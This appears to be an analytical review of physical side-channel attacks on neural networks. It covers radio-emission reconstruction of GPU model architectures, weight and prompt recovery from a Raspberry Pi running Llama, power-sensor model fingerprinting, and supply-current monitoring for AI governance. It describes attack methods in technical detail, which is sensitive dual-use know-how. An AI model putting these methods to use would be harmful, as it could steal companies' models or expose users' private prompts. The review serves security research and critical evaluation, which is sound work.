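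In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues measured this effect on an Nvidia RTX 2080. The card's memory makes 13.6 billion transfers a second, and the signal appeared at one eighth of that rate, around 1,700 MHz. It was spread over a range of frequencies because manufacturers deliberately vary the clock speed slightly to meet emission standards, which limit a signal's strength at any one frequency. This spreading makes the signal harder to filter from noise. Liang and colleagues recorded the pattern of variation on a card they controlled and reversed it in the recordings, which concentrated the energy back into a band about 0.4 MHz wide.

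A neural network runs its layers in order, and each type of layer uses memory differently. In these recordings, a convolutional layer starts with sharp spikes as data moves in and ends with a gap, while a fully connected layer produces a much more even signal. A pooling layer, which shrinks the image, is too short to see clearly, but the attacker can infer it because the next convolution takes less time.

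The length of each stretch also gives clues about the layer's size. For one input size, a layer with 32 kernels of 3 by 3 weights lasted about 14,200 samples, one with 64 kernels lasted 27,500, and one with 128 lasted 52,800. But Liang and colleagues found that very different layers can overlap in duration, such as one with 64 kernels of 3 by 3 and one with 256 kernels of 5 by 5 applied only at every fourth position.

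### From the power cable to the next room

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) got the best earlier results, in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, by placing a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The magnetic field around the cable drops sharply whenever the GPU finishes one step of a neural network and waits to begin the next. The researchers trained a second network to label each sample of the signal with the step that produced it, and on an Nvidia Titan V it labelled 96.8% of samples correctly. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The attacker had to know the input's size but not its contents.

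Liang and colleagues moved the attacker two metres away, in some tests behind a 16 cm drywall partition, but they identified the layers by eye, could hardly tell the shortest ones apart and described their results as preliminary. Xiao and colleagues call ModelSpy the first long-range attack of its kind, which is true only in that it automatically reconstructs whole architectures it hasn't seen before.

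### How ModelSpy turns a signal into layers

ModelSpy's antenna and receiver fit in a 20-litre backpack. The receiver can't tune above 6 GHz, which is below the memory clocks of all the cards tested. However, the same activity was visible anywhere between 5 and 6 GHz. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to abrupt jumps in memory traffic, because a sudden change in a wave's strength spreads energy far from the wave's own frequency. Their calculation treats the memory clock as a representative source, so it doesn't establish which component produces the signal at 5 GHz.

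The software first removes isolated spikes and averages the recording down to 10,000 values a second. A typical recording lasts 0.12 seconds, which leaves about 1,200 values. A neural network then processes them in three stages. The first uses the whole recording to describe each time step, because a short dip is hard to interpret without knowing what came before and after it. The second assigns each step a layer type, such as convolution or attention. The third estimates each layer's hyperparameters, which are settings such as kernel size or the number of attention heads. It makes an estimate at every time step in the layer and keeps the most common one.

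Such a network needs many labelled examples, and labelling radio recordings is slow because the receiver and the GPU run on separate clocks. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained it mostly on logs of memory activity, which profiling software on the attacker's own GPU can collect and label automatically. The logs rise and fall in step with the radio signal and contain much less noise. The researchers generated 2,820 architectures. They trained the network first on memory logs from 2,300, then on radio recordings from 260, and kept the other 260 for testing. Including the memory logs raised the share of time steps the network labelled correctly from 92.5% to 97.6%.

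None of the test architectures appeared in the training set, but both sets mixed random networks with altered versions of well-known ones. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the attack performs poorly on unconventional designs missing from the training set, such as layers with even-sized kernels. An original architecture is therefore better protected than the test results suggest, at least until attackers add similar designs to their training data.

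### What 97.6% and 94% measure

Xiao and colleagues tested five consumer Nvidia cards released between 2020 and 2023: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. They tested no data-centre cards. They placed the antenna one metre from the computer unless a test required another distance.

ModelSpy's 97.6% accuracy is the share of time steps it labelled with the right layer type, averaged over the five cards, not the share of layers or whole models it identified correctly. If a convolution lasts 500 time steps and a pooling layer lasts five, the convolution counts a hundred times as much, so the attack could miss many short layers and still score very well.

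A better measure of the recovered structure is the edit distance. This is the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the true sequence, divided by the true number of layers. ModelSpy's edit distance averaged 0.14, or about 14 corrections per 100 layers, and was 0.20 for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. One wrong time step in the middle of a convolution can split it into three layers, which takes two corrections, so a few scattered errors can distort the sequence considerably. An attacker could remove some of these errors with simple rules, as Maia and colleagues did by merging neighbouring steps of the same type and deleting impossible sequences.

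The 94.0% is the share of estimated hyperparameters that matched the true values. Accuracy exceeded 89.6% for convolutional layers and for Transformer layers, which language models use, but was 78.3% for LSTM layers, an older design for processing sequences. If a network has 50 hyperparameters and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The errors probably aren't independent, and an attacker can correct some of them because each layer's output has to fit the next layer's input.

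Press accounts confuse these measures. AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed* reports that a model's "core structure" could be estimated with up to 97.6% accuracy on "the latest GPUs". Popular Science starts with a similar description but later explains correctly that the percentage applies to individual points in the signal. Both articles also misleadingly write "up to" 97.6%, although the figure is an average.

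### Distance, walls and unfamiliar software

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack under other conditions on the RTX 3060 Ti, with 100 architectures for each. In every row of the table, they trained the attack on models running in PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks. They also tested it on PyTorch models, except in the last row, where the models ran in TensorFlow, another such library.

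| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly | Hyperparameters correct |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind glass | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Behind wood | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Behind concrete | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

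Walls make little difference, as expected, since Wi-Fi uses nearly the same frequencies and passes through office walls. Distance matters more. The share of time steps labelled correctly fell from 86.7% at five metres to 42.3% at seven, and Xiao and colleagues consider the attack effective up to six. In open space, the strength of a radio wave is inversely proportional to distance, so moving from five metres to seven weakens it by only 29%. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the signal was already close to the noise level at five metres, and a more sensitive antenna should extend the range. Xiao and colleagues report a preliminary success from more than ten metres with a dish antenna, but give no accuracy for it.

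Unfamiliar software lowered the results more than a concrete wall did, because the two libraries carry out the same layer differently. Training on both libraries raised the TensorFlow result to 95.0%. Unfamiliar hardware also lowers the results. The average fell to 70.5% when the training card and the victim's card belonged to different generations, compared with 85.5% to 91.6% for different cards of the same generation. The attacker doesn't strictly need to know which GPU the victim has, but the results are much less reliable without that knowledge.

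These attacks also require the GPU to be under heavy load. The models in ModelSpy's tests processed between 64 and 784 images at once. Liang and colleagues could recognise a model's layers when it processed single images of 96 by 96 pixels, but not when it processed batches of three images of 28 by 28. A camera that analyses one frame at a time may therefore be harder to attack than these tests suggest, even though Xiao and colleagues use self-driving cars as a leading example.

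### Where the far field begins

Engineers call the region close to an emitting source the near field and the region beyond it the far field. The usual boundary is

*R* = 2*D*²/λ,

where *D* is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. It comes from comparing two paths to an antenna at distance *R*, one from the centre of the source and one from its edge. The path from the edge is longer by about *D*²/8*R*. At the boundary this difference is one sixteenth of a wavelength, so waves from all parts of the source arrive almost in step. Closer in, they partly cancel one another in a pattern that changes with distance and direction. In the far field the pattern is stable and the signal weakens steadily, which makes it possible to predict the strength at one distance from a measurement at another.

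Horvath and colleagues apply the formula to the chip of an RTX 4090, which they take to be 2.5 cm across. At 2,565 MHz the wavelength is about 12 cm, so the far field begins about 1 cm from the chip. But they add that the signal could come from the circuit board and its wiring rather than the chip. A large graphics card is about 30 cm long. With *D* = 0.3 m and λ = 0.117 m, the boundary is 2 × 0.09 / 0.117, or about 1.5 m. At ModelSpy's 5 GHz, the wavelength is 6 cm and the boundary is 3 m.

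If the whole card radiates, most measurements at one metre are still in the near field, including ModelSpy's standard test. They still show what an attacker at one metre could record, but it is risky to use them to predict what an antenna across a large room would receive. ModelSpy's results at five metres are well within the far field whether or not the whole card radiates.

### A language model recorded from one metre

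Kraken, the study that recovered 288 weights with a probe, also includes an exploratory experiment with an antenna. Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090 and recorded the GPU's emissions from 25 cm, and from 100 cm through a sheet of glass. The memory signal was much stronger, but they tuned to the GPU's core clock because its signal is more directly tied to the arithmetic and so more likely to carry traces of individual numbers. Memory traffic mainly shows which operation is running.

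The length of the response was the easiest information to see in the recording. Each pass through the model appears as a separate block, so an eavesdropper can count the tokens. The first block is the longest. Responses took longer with larger batches, though not in proportion to batch size. An eavesdropper who had practised on the same GPU and model might estimate the batch size from this, but the estimate would be uncertain because a long prompt would also lengthen the first block.

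Horvath and colleagues then applied the standard leakage test. With 50,000 traces, they found clear differences between fixed and random inputs. With 300,000, they found differences when they changed a single weight, at batch sizes of both 32 and 128. However, they filled each batch with copies of the same input. The copies produce the same bit flips, so their signals add up. On a real server, the other requests in a batch would come from other people and mostly add noise to the signal from any one prompt. The experiment therefore shows that large batches don't eliminate the leakage, but it doesn't show that an eavesdropper could pick out one user's data.

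They also tried to identify weights by correlation power analysis, from 100 cm through the glass. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights in a sum and looked only for the eighth, which left 5,106 candidates. They recorded each of 4,000 inputs 500 times, or two million traces in all. Averaging 500 recordings reduces random noise about 22-fold. In the three weight matrices they tested, the true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates. Random ranking would place it around 2,550th on average, so the signal probably carried some information about the weights.

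This is still very far from stealing a model. An attacker wouldn't know the other seven weights, and so would face the 44-bit search that makes recovering a whole model take so much computation. Horvath and colleagues present the three weights as examples, so others may rank worse, and they write that exploiting the leakage "is not yet practical". One million traces at 25 cm without the glass gave better results than two million at 100 cm, so distance and the glass together make the attack harder.

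### What an architecture is worth without weights

A stolen architecture helps most with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. An attacker without access to the victim's weights can train a substitute model, find changes that fool it, and hope that they also fool the victim's model. The attack works better when the two models are alike.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on five image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, attacks using substitutes with the recovered architecture fooled the victim 54% of the time on average, compared with 31% for a mixture of common architectures and 56% for the exact architecture. The gain is large, but much of it comes from identifying the right family of models, such as Transformers or convolutional networks. Against ResNet-101, a substitute built on the smaller ResNet-34 succeeded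 56% of the time, the same rate as ModelSpy's reconstruction. Against a vision Transformer, substitutes from other families never exceeded 20%, while ModelSpy's reached 59%.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the recovered architectures from scratch and found that they performed within one percentage point of the originals. This is weak evidence that the copies were faithful, since different architectures can perform equally well. In a similar test by Maia and colleagues, a reconstruction of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, scored 85%, compared with 82% for the original. Even with the correct architecture, an attacker has to supply the training data and pay for the training, which is most of the cost of a large model.

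For a language model, the architecture is therefore worth much less than the weights, and Llama's is already public. A competitor who learned the layer count and sizes of a secret model could estimate its size and running cost. An attacker trying to recover the weights would need the same information, but would also need to know how the software arranges each calculation in the chip's registers, which ModelSpy doesn't reveal.

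### Whether this threatens AI servers

Xiao and colleagues suggest that an insider at a startup could record a model on a production server. Popular Science imagines someone walking down a hallway with a backpack and leaving with the blueprint of the model running on that floor. Such attacks are plausible against an office computer with one gaming card, which would count as a production server if the startup served its customers from it. They are also plausible against the roadside computers that Xiao and colleagues mention, which a stranger could approach without attracting attention.

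The experiments don't support the claim for the machines that run large language models. Xiao and colleagues show recordings of Llama and of a model they label ChatGPT, but they reconstructed neither and don't state what they ran under the ChatGPT name. The only well-known language model among their measured reconstructions is BERT, which analyses text and doesn't generate it token by token. The method reconstructed BERT variants with an edit distance of 0.093, so it can recognise Transformer layers.

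A large model also runs on several GPUs at once, and their signals would reach the antenna together. Xiao and colleagues propose separating them with several antennas, but leave this to future work. Separating them could be very difficult. Even a Wi-Fi router on a neighbouring frequency, one metre away, reduced the share of correct labels by nearly nine percentage points. A second GPU of the same type would emit in the same band and do similar work at the same time. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs side by side in a metal case that blocks part of the signal, in a room full of other servers.

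Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have their memory in the same package as the processor, millimetres away, while gaming cards have separate memory chips spread over the circuit board. Shorter wires usually radiate less, but data-centre GPUs also use more power, and neither ModelSpy nor Kraken tested one. An attacker would also have to get within about six metres of the right machine, which is easy in a shared office building but in a data centre usually means getting past security.

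## Responses and prompts recovered from a small computer's radio emissions

In October 2026, Alhalawani and colleagues showed that radio emissions can expose some of the text in users' prompts and responses, as well as the company's weights and architectures. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a bare computer about the size of a credit card, and placed a small magnetic probe on the underside of its circuit board. They recognised words in the model's response from single recordings. The chip they attacked is a CPU, but the result is relevant to GPUs because the leak came from the multiplication by a table of weights that ends every pass through the model, and a GPU running this model does the same multiplication.

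Other researchers had already recovered tokens through shared CPU caches (*I Know What You Said*, 2025), but that requires a spy program on the victim's machine. Physical attacks on users' data had been limited to much smaller networks. *CSI Neural Network* (2018) describes recovering each input to a known network from a single measurement. *Leaky Nets* (2021) gives an example of a profiling attack on a fitness tracker. The attacker feeds the tracker controlled inputs, learns how its emissions change, and then reads a wearer's heart data from them in normal use. Alhalawani and colleagues applied the same approach to a language model.

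### The last multiplication

The target is *z* = *Wh*, the step that turns the hidden state into a score for each of the 128,256 tokens. Each score uses one row of the weight table *W*:

*z*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₁*h*₁ + *W*ᵢ₂*h*₂ + … + *W*ᵢ,₂₀₄₈*h*₂₀₄₈.

Here the weights are public and the attacker searches for the secret input, whereas in the attacks on weights the attacker knew the inputs and searched for the weights. The chip multiplies every number in *h* by 128,256 different weights within one pass, always in the same order. This repetition is probably why a single recording can be enough, even though a conversation happens only once.

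On the Pi, the multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds and produced a trace of 11.25 million points. The full multiplication consists of about 263 million small ones, so each point covers roughly 23 of them. Alhalawani and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise the overall pattern rather than predict individual bit flips as correlation power analysis does.

### Choosing among 50 words

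To collect examples, the researchers used the prompt "Say the words 'hello W' and nothing else, with no punctuation", replacing W with one of 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". The model's reply was always two tokens long, with the chosen word second. The researchers made 120,750 recordings of the pass that produced this word, trained on 84,524 of them, and kept 18,113 for the final test.

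The researchers converted each recording into a spectrogram, an image that shows the strength of each frequency over time. They then retrained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs, to identify the word. It was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

The results depended heavily on the method. Networks that received the raw trace never exceeded 7%, even with 1.16 billion parameters. In a trial with 30 words, the best network without prior training on photographs reached 23.9%, while ResNet-18 reached 98.3%. An engineer who had tried only the raw trace might have concluded that the Pi hardly leaked, so a failed attack is poor evidence that a device is safe.

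Alhalawani and colleagues also hid parts of the spectrogram to locate the information. Accuracy fell almost to zero when they hid a single tile in the middle third of the recording, at frequencies below 150 MHz. Hiding tiles at either end of the recording made little difference. The chip mostly loads weights in the first part of the recording, performs the multiplications in the middle, and then converts the results from a compressed number format.

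The classifier always outputs one of its 50 words, even when the model has written something else. Its confidence was usually lower for random English words, but often just as high for medical words it had never seen. Alhalawani and colleagues point out that an attacker would still learn that the conversation was medical. But the attacker couldn't trust an output of "cancer", since the model might have written a different medical word.

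The fixed prompt is a more serious reason not to read 97.2% as the accuracy of eavesdropping on a chat, because it means each word always comes from exactly the same hidden state. The 2,415 recordings of a word are therefore all of the same calculation, and the classifier had to tell only 50 calculations apart. In real conversations, the model can produce "cancer" from many different hidden states.

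### Estimating the hidden state

In the next attack, the attacker scores every token in the vocabulary rather than only the words on a list. A network estimates all 2,048 numbers in *h* from the spectrogram, and the attacker multiplies the estimate by the public table *W* to get the scores.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. In an invented example with two numbers instead of 2,048, *h* is (3, 1) and the rows are (2, 1) for "doctor", (2, 0) for "nurse" and (−1, 2) for "table". The scores are 7, 6 and −1, so "doctor" has the highest score. If the attacker estimates *h* as (3, −0.5), the scores become 5.5, 6 and −4, and "nurse" scores highest. A small error often gives a related word, because words with similar uses tend to have similar rows.

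On new recordings of the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first out of 128,256 in 94.3% of cases. This attack needed more training data than the classifier:

| Recordings per word | Choosing among 50 words | Ranking the full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

The network was trained on all 50 hidden states, so it could do well at ranking the full vocabulary by recognising the word and reproducing the state it had memorised. That task may therefore be little harder than choosing among the 50 words. Words left out of training are a much better test of whether the network can recover a hidden state from radio emissions.

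### Words the attacker never profiled

Alhalawani and colleagues kept 25 words out of the training data. At first, the correct word had a median rank of 1,327, partly because hidden states for different words are similar. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. The network mostly learned what the states had in common, so the researchers subtracted the average state, trained the network to predict the remainder, and added the average back afterwards.

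They then changed the training to score the whole vocabulary and reward a high rank for the correct token, rather than reward an estimate that pointed in the right direction. In the best version, they also penalised the highest-scoring wrong token by an extra margin.

| Training method | Correct word in top 5 | Correct word in top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not reported | 11.8% | 1,327 |
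| Average state subtracted | 2.6% | 28.7% | 443 |
| Full vocabulary scored | 0.0% | 63.8% | 55 |
| Full vocabulary scored, with margin | 0.0% | 67.0% | 54 |

The attack's top-1 accuracy on unseen words was 0% before the researchers scored the full vocabulary. It must still have been 0% afterwards, since the correct word never reached the top five. The final training step moved the correct word much closer to the top in most cases, but the attack no longer produced the few near-perfect answers of the earlier version.

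The unseen words' median rank of 54 is suspiciously close to 50, the number of profiled words. Training rewarded the network for ranking the profiled words highly. If it now places all of them at the top for any medical-sounding recording, an unseen word can't rank higher than 51st. The attack would then be stronger than the median suggests, because an attacker could set the profiled words aside and look at the next few. But it could also be weaker, because a network that had learned only to favour health vocabulary would rank unseen medical words fairly high whatever the recording contained. Pairing the unseen words with recordings of other words would distinguish these explanations, but Alhalawani and colleagues report no such test.

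An attacker could use a language model to pick a plausible sentence from the top 100 candidates at each position. But if each word independently has a 67% chance of being among the candidates, all the words of a ten-word phrase will be there only 1.8% of the time. Profiling the whole vocabulary instead, with 500 recordings per token, would take 64 million recordings, or about two years at one per second, and would still cover each token in only one context.

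### From the hidden state to the prompt

The hidden state also carries information about the prompt, and can in principle contain the whole prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts to a standard language model almost certainly never produce the same hidden state at the last token. The proof doesn't cover deliberate rounding of the numbers, which the compressed model on the Pi uses.

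They also give an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt. It tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed state, keeps the match, and moves on to the second position. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts without error. Both methods require the model's weights and a precise copy of the hidden state at every position. The eavesdropper on the Pi has one noisy estimate of one state. Recording the last multiplication wouldn't provide the other states, because inference software normally performs it only for the final position in the prompt.

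Alhalawani and colleagues instead trained a network to write a likely prompt from a single state. They adapted a method from *Language Model Inversion* (2023), which showed that a model's probabilities for the next token often reveal the text before it. Their version turns the 2,048 numbers into 48 artificial "words" and feeds these to T5, an existing text-generation network. They trained it on about 2.55 million pairs of prompts and hidden states. Since anyone can run Llama, they generated all the pairs in software, without further recordings.

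In 1,024 tests on states estimated from radio recordings, the reconstructed prompt contained the chosen word 88.7% of the time, and its meaning had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original's. For the prompt with "coping", the reconstruction was "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words", an accurate paraphrase. Other reconstructions shortened "influenza" to "influen" and replaced "sadness" with "sleep".

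These results are weak evidence of how well the attack would recover a private question. The secret word appeared in the response as well as in the prompt, and the token attack already recovered profiled words 94.3% of the time. The submitted prompts differed by only one word, so even a fixed guess with the wrong word might score well on similarity. Alhalawani and colleagues give no baseline for such a guess. They excluded their own prompt templates from the training data but included 136,000 prompts generated from other generic templates, which may explain why the reconstructions sound so much like instructions to repeat a phrase. A more convincing test would use a prompt whose secret never appears in the answer, such as a list of symptoms to which the model replies "See a doctor."

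Longer responses could make the attack stronger. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) combined a model's probabilities over several steps. They exactly recovered two to three and a half times as many prompts as earlier methods, in one case raising the rate from 17% to 60%. All 128,256 scores come from the 2,048 numbers in *h*, so the probabilities carry nearly the same information as the state. An eavesdropper gets another state with every token of the response, but it is not known whether combining these states would overcome the noise in radio estimates.

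### What the laboratory setup made easier

A program on the Pi sent a signal through one of the board's pins to mark the last multiplication. Alhalawani and colleagues used this signal to cut every recording at the same place. A real attacker wouldn't have the signal, but could probably find the right section by its shape, since the model's 16 layers and the last multiplication are clearly visible in the trace. The researchers also fixed the processor at 1,500 MHz, below its normal maximum of 2,400 MHz. This gave them more measurements per multiplication and prevented changes in clock speed from stretching the pattern.

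The attack assumes that the attacker trains on one device and targets another. But the test recordings came from the same collection as the training recordings, and Alhalawani and colleagues report no results for a second Pi. They acknowledge that recordings made in different sessions would vary and suggest training on several sessions. ModelSpy was less accurate when the victim's graphics card differed from the attacker's, so some loss of accuracy seems likely here too, although two boards of the same model should differ less.

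The researchers also varied the prompt less than the attack requires. They compared the hidden states produced by 17 versions of the instruction. The states for the same word in different prompts had an average similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for different words in the same prompt, so the word influences the state only slightly more than the surrounding instruction does. All 17 versions asked the model to repeat a word, and a model that chooses the word itself may have quite different states.

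In normal use, chat software often draws the next token at random, so even a perfect estimate of *h* will sometimes lead to the wrong word.

Alhalawani and colleagues propose shielding, randomising the order of the calculations, and masking, but test none of them. Masking would add less computation here than if it were used to protect all the weights, because *W* contains only about a fifth of them and the chip would double its work only for this step. An attacker could instead record the steps just before, where the chip would still handle *h* unmasked.

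### Why public weights help

The three attacks depend on public weights to different degrees. To choose among 50 words, an attacker needs only recordings with known words, and can make these on a purchased sealed product without seeing the model inside. Ranking the full vocabulary requires the table *W* and the true hidden state for every training recording. Reconstructing prompts requires millions more hidden states, which an attacker who can run the model can easily generate. *SpliTEE* (2026) likewise assumes that a dishonest GPU operator can run a local copy of the model, and uses it with public text to train a prompt reconstructor.

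If the weights are secret, the attacker can't use the second and third attacks without stealing *W* and a way to compute hidden states. A similar public model might help a little. *Language Model Inversion* reports that its method transfers between models of the same family, and Nazir and colleagues propose a way to transfer theirs between families. But both methods use token probabilities, and a token has the same meaning in different models. The 17th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 17th number in another's, so a reconstructor trained on one model's states generally won't work on another's. A fine-tuned version of a public model is probably an exception, because fine-tuning usually changes the states only moderately.

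### What would have to hold on a GPU with many users

An attacker would first need a signal with enough detail. At 16 bits per weight, *W* is about 525 MB, and an RTX 4090 can read about a terabyte per second from memory. The last multiplication would therefore take about half a millisecond, roughly a fortieth of the time it took on the Pi. Alhalawani and colleagues expect higher clock speeds and parallel calculation to make GPUs harder targets. However, parallelism may also help the attacker, because many of the simultaneous multiplications use the same numbers from *h*. Spreading a large model over several GPUs doesn't necessarily protect the state either, because in a common arrangement each GPU scores part of the vocabulary and so needs all of *h*.

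Batching is a bigger obstacle. If a server processes 32 users together, the GPU multiplies each piece of *W* by 32 hidden states at almost the same time. If all 32 contribute equally, the target accounts for only 1/32 of the variation that depends on users' data. The attacker can't make up for this with more recordings, because the conversation happens only once. The attacker would also have to work out which part of the signal belonged to which user. Measurements of an H100 in *From Servers to Sites* (2026) show its total power rising and falling with the number of active requests, so changes in the number of users could easily hide the much smaller differences between words.

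The attacker would also need somewhere to put the probe. The Pi's board is small and easy to reach from below, but a server GPU sits under a large cooler inside a metal case. To practise, the attacker would need a similar machine running the same model and software, with batches like those on the victim's server.

The closest attempt by radio is Kraken's antenna experiment on the same Llama model. Horvath and colleagues tested for input leakage only in the model's first layer and recovered no text. Their receiver took four million samples per second, which would give about 2,000 points for the last multiplication, compared with 11.25 million on the Pi. A faster receiver could record far more points, so their result doesn't rule out a better attack.

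Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, came closer to recovering private information from a data-centre GPU, using the power reading for a whole A100. They studied models that compress part of the conversation into a fixed-size memory and send each token through a few specialised subnetworks called experts. The attacker adds harmless text to the victim's stored session and runs that session in a batch with 15 copies of a known one. If the victim's history activates different experts from the known session, the GPU does more work and the power reading stays high for longer. Batching helps the attacker here because the attacker controls everything else in the batch.

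Fu and colleagues used these delays to estimate the ages of 60 synthetic authors, with an average error of 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. When they removed other parts of the stored conversation from the comparison, the error fell to 7.8 years, but this required more than five minutes of measurements per author. The attack requires a service that lets the attacker add text to someone else's session, which a sensible provider wouldn't allow.

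The researchers obtained much more specific information from an FPGA running at 10 MHz. By measuring its power while it read part of a model's memory, they identified which of four private facts the memory contained for 51 of 64 people whose data they hadn't used for training. They describe this as the result of one complete read, but each test recording was an average of 25 complete runs, and the chip repeated every step 64 times within each run. On a server, an attacker would have to make the machine repeat the victim's calculation in the same way.

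## What power draw and heat reveal about the workload

An attacker doesn't always need a probe or an antenna, because a graphics card measures its own total power and reports it to software. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula for the power a chip uses when its transistors switch:

*P* = α*CV*²*f*,

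where α is the fraction of time the transistors spend switching, *C* is the capacitance they charge, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. A busier chip has a higher α and draws more power, but the total is the same whichever transistors do the switching. It is therefore good evidence of how hard a GPU is working and poor evidence of what it is working on. Nearly all the power turns into heat, so the card's temperature follows its power with a delay.

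### The sensor on the card

A GPU card draws most of its power through cables, and up to 75 watts through the slot that connects it to the computer. On most Nvidia cards, the current passes through small resistors, and a monitoring chip calculates the current from the voltage across them. Nvidia's driver, the software through which programs use the card, then reports the power in watts, which users can normally read without administrator rights.

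Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested this sensor on more than 70 Nvidia GPUs. On the A100, the reading updates only every 100 milliseconds and averages 25 of them, so the sensor does not measure what the card does in the other 75. For one program that ran for about a third of a second, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. The H100 can report the same 25-millisecond average, but by default it reports an average over the past second, as do the gaming cards of the A100's generation. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), slow updates have forced researchers to lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to get enough readings.

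The readings were also wrong by up to about 5% on most cards, but the error on any one card was almost perfectly proportional to the true power. An attacker can therefore reliably compare two workloads on the same card, but a classifier trained on one card may do worse on another.

### Energon identifies models from seven readings a second

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used the driver's power and temperature readings to identify transformer models. Each trace recorded both readings seven times a second for 120 seconds while one model ran repeatedly. They collected 100 traces per model, trained a neural network on 80 and tested it on the other 20. Most experiments used an A40, a data-centre card.

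The largest language models had about three billion weights, far fewer than the models behind a chat service. All the language models had an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output, a design common in translation. The attack estimated the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which are the parallel parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another.

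| What the attack had to identify | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in custom models | 4 | 100% |
| Layers in custom models with 16 heads | 4 | 96.25% |
| Family of a public language model | 4 | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Attention heads in T5 models | 4 | 100% |
| Layers in Meta's translation models | 2 | 100% |
| Family of a public vision model | 4 | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |

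In these tests, the network chose each answer from a fixed list. Four of the eight public language models belonged to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. Each T5 model also had a different number of attention heads, so the network could get the number right by recognising the model from another property, such as its size, without measuring anything about attention. It would be wrong about an original model with 20 heads, because 20 was not among the choices. Chaudhuri and colleagues reply that the most downloaded models share a small set of configurations, which is a fair defence if the attacker only wants to know which public model a company uses.

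Early in the work, they recorded single runs on a laptop GPU and saw power rise in steps while the decoder wrote its output. They attribute the steps to the growing text that the decoder has to process. Some of the rise may come from the GPU itself, since Yang and colleagues found GPUs whose power took several hundred milliseconds to rise after work began. On the A40, the clearest difference between models was how much power they drew.

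The attack tolerated some interference. When a large matrix multiplication ran on the same card, the network still identified the language model's family 89.25% of the time on average. Its accuracy within the Meta and T5 families fell from 100% to 92% and 87%, respectively. However, a steady background load is easier to learn than the load from a chat service whose number of users changes every second.

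Temperature is an even slower signal than power, because a card takes many seconds to warm up or cool down. Chaudhuri and colleagues let the card cool to 28 °C before each recording, which an attacker on a busy server couldn't do. They gave the network both power and temperature readings, so the results don't show how much temperature would reveal by itself.

### Training and inference on the supply cable

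An instrument on the power cable, such as Maia and colleagues' magnetic sensor, can take readings far faster than the card's own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables of an H200, a data-centre GPU newer than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million samples a second, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data, compared with 55% for always choosing the most common class.

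Training stands out because the GPU follows each forward pass through the layers with a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and the current dips. Inference has only the forward pass. But Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained only prefill, whereas a chat server spends much of its time in decode.

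Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, included decode among the workloads. He used the same type of GPU, sampled the current about 200,000 times a second and recorded 23.4 hours in total. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 numbers that didn't depend on the overall strength of the current, such as how the signal's energy was divided among frequencies.

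Kimpson fitted a detector to data from idle time, prefill and decode, with no examples of model training. The detector was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. A window unlike the others is isolated after fewer splits and gets a higher score. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of model-training windows. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones.

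A flag means only that the current differs from the data used to fit the detector. The detector flagged programs unrelated to AI 99.8% of the time. When Kimpson left prefill out of the fitted data, the detector flagged all of the prefill, so the current also differs between the two phases of inference. That makes sense, because arithmetic limits the speed of prefill and memory limits the speed of decode.

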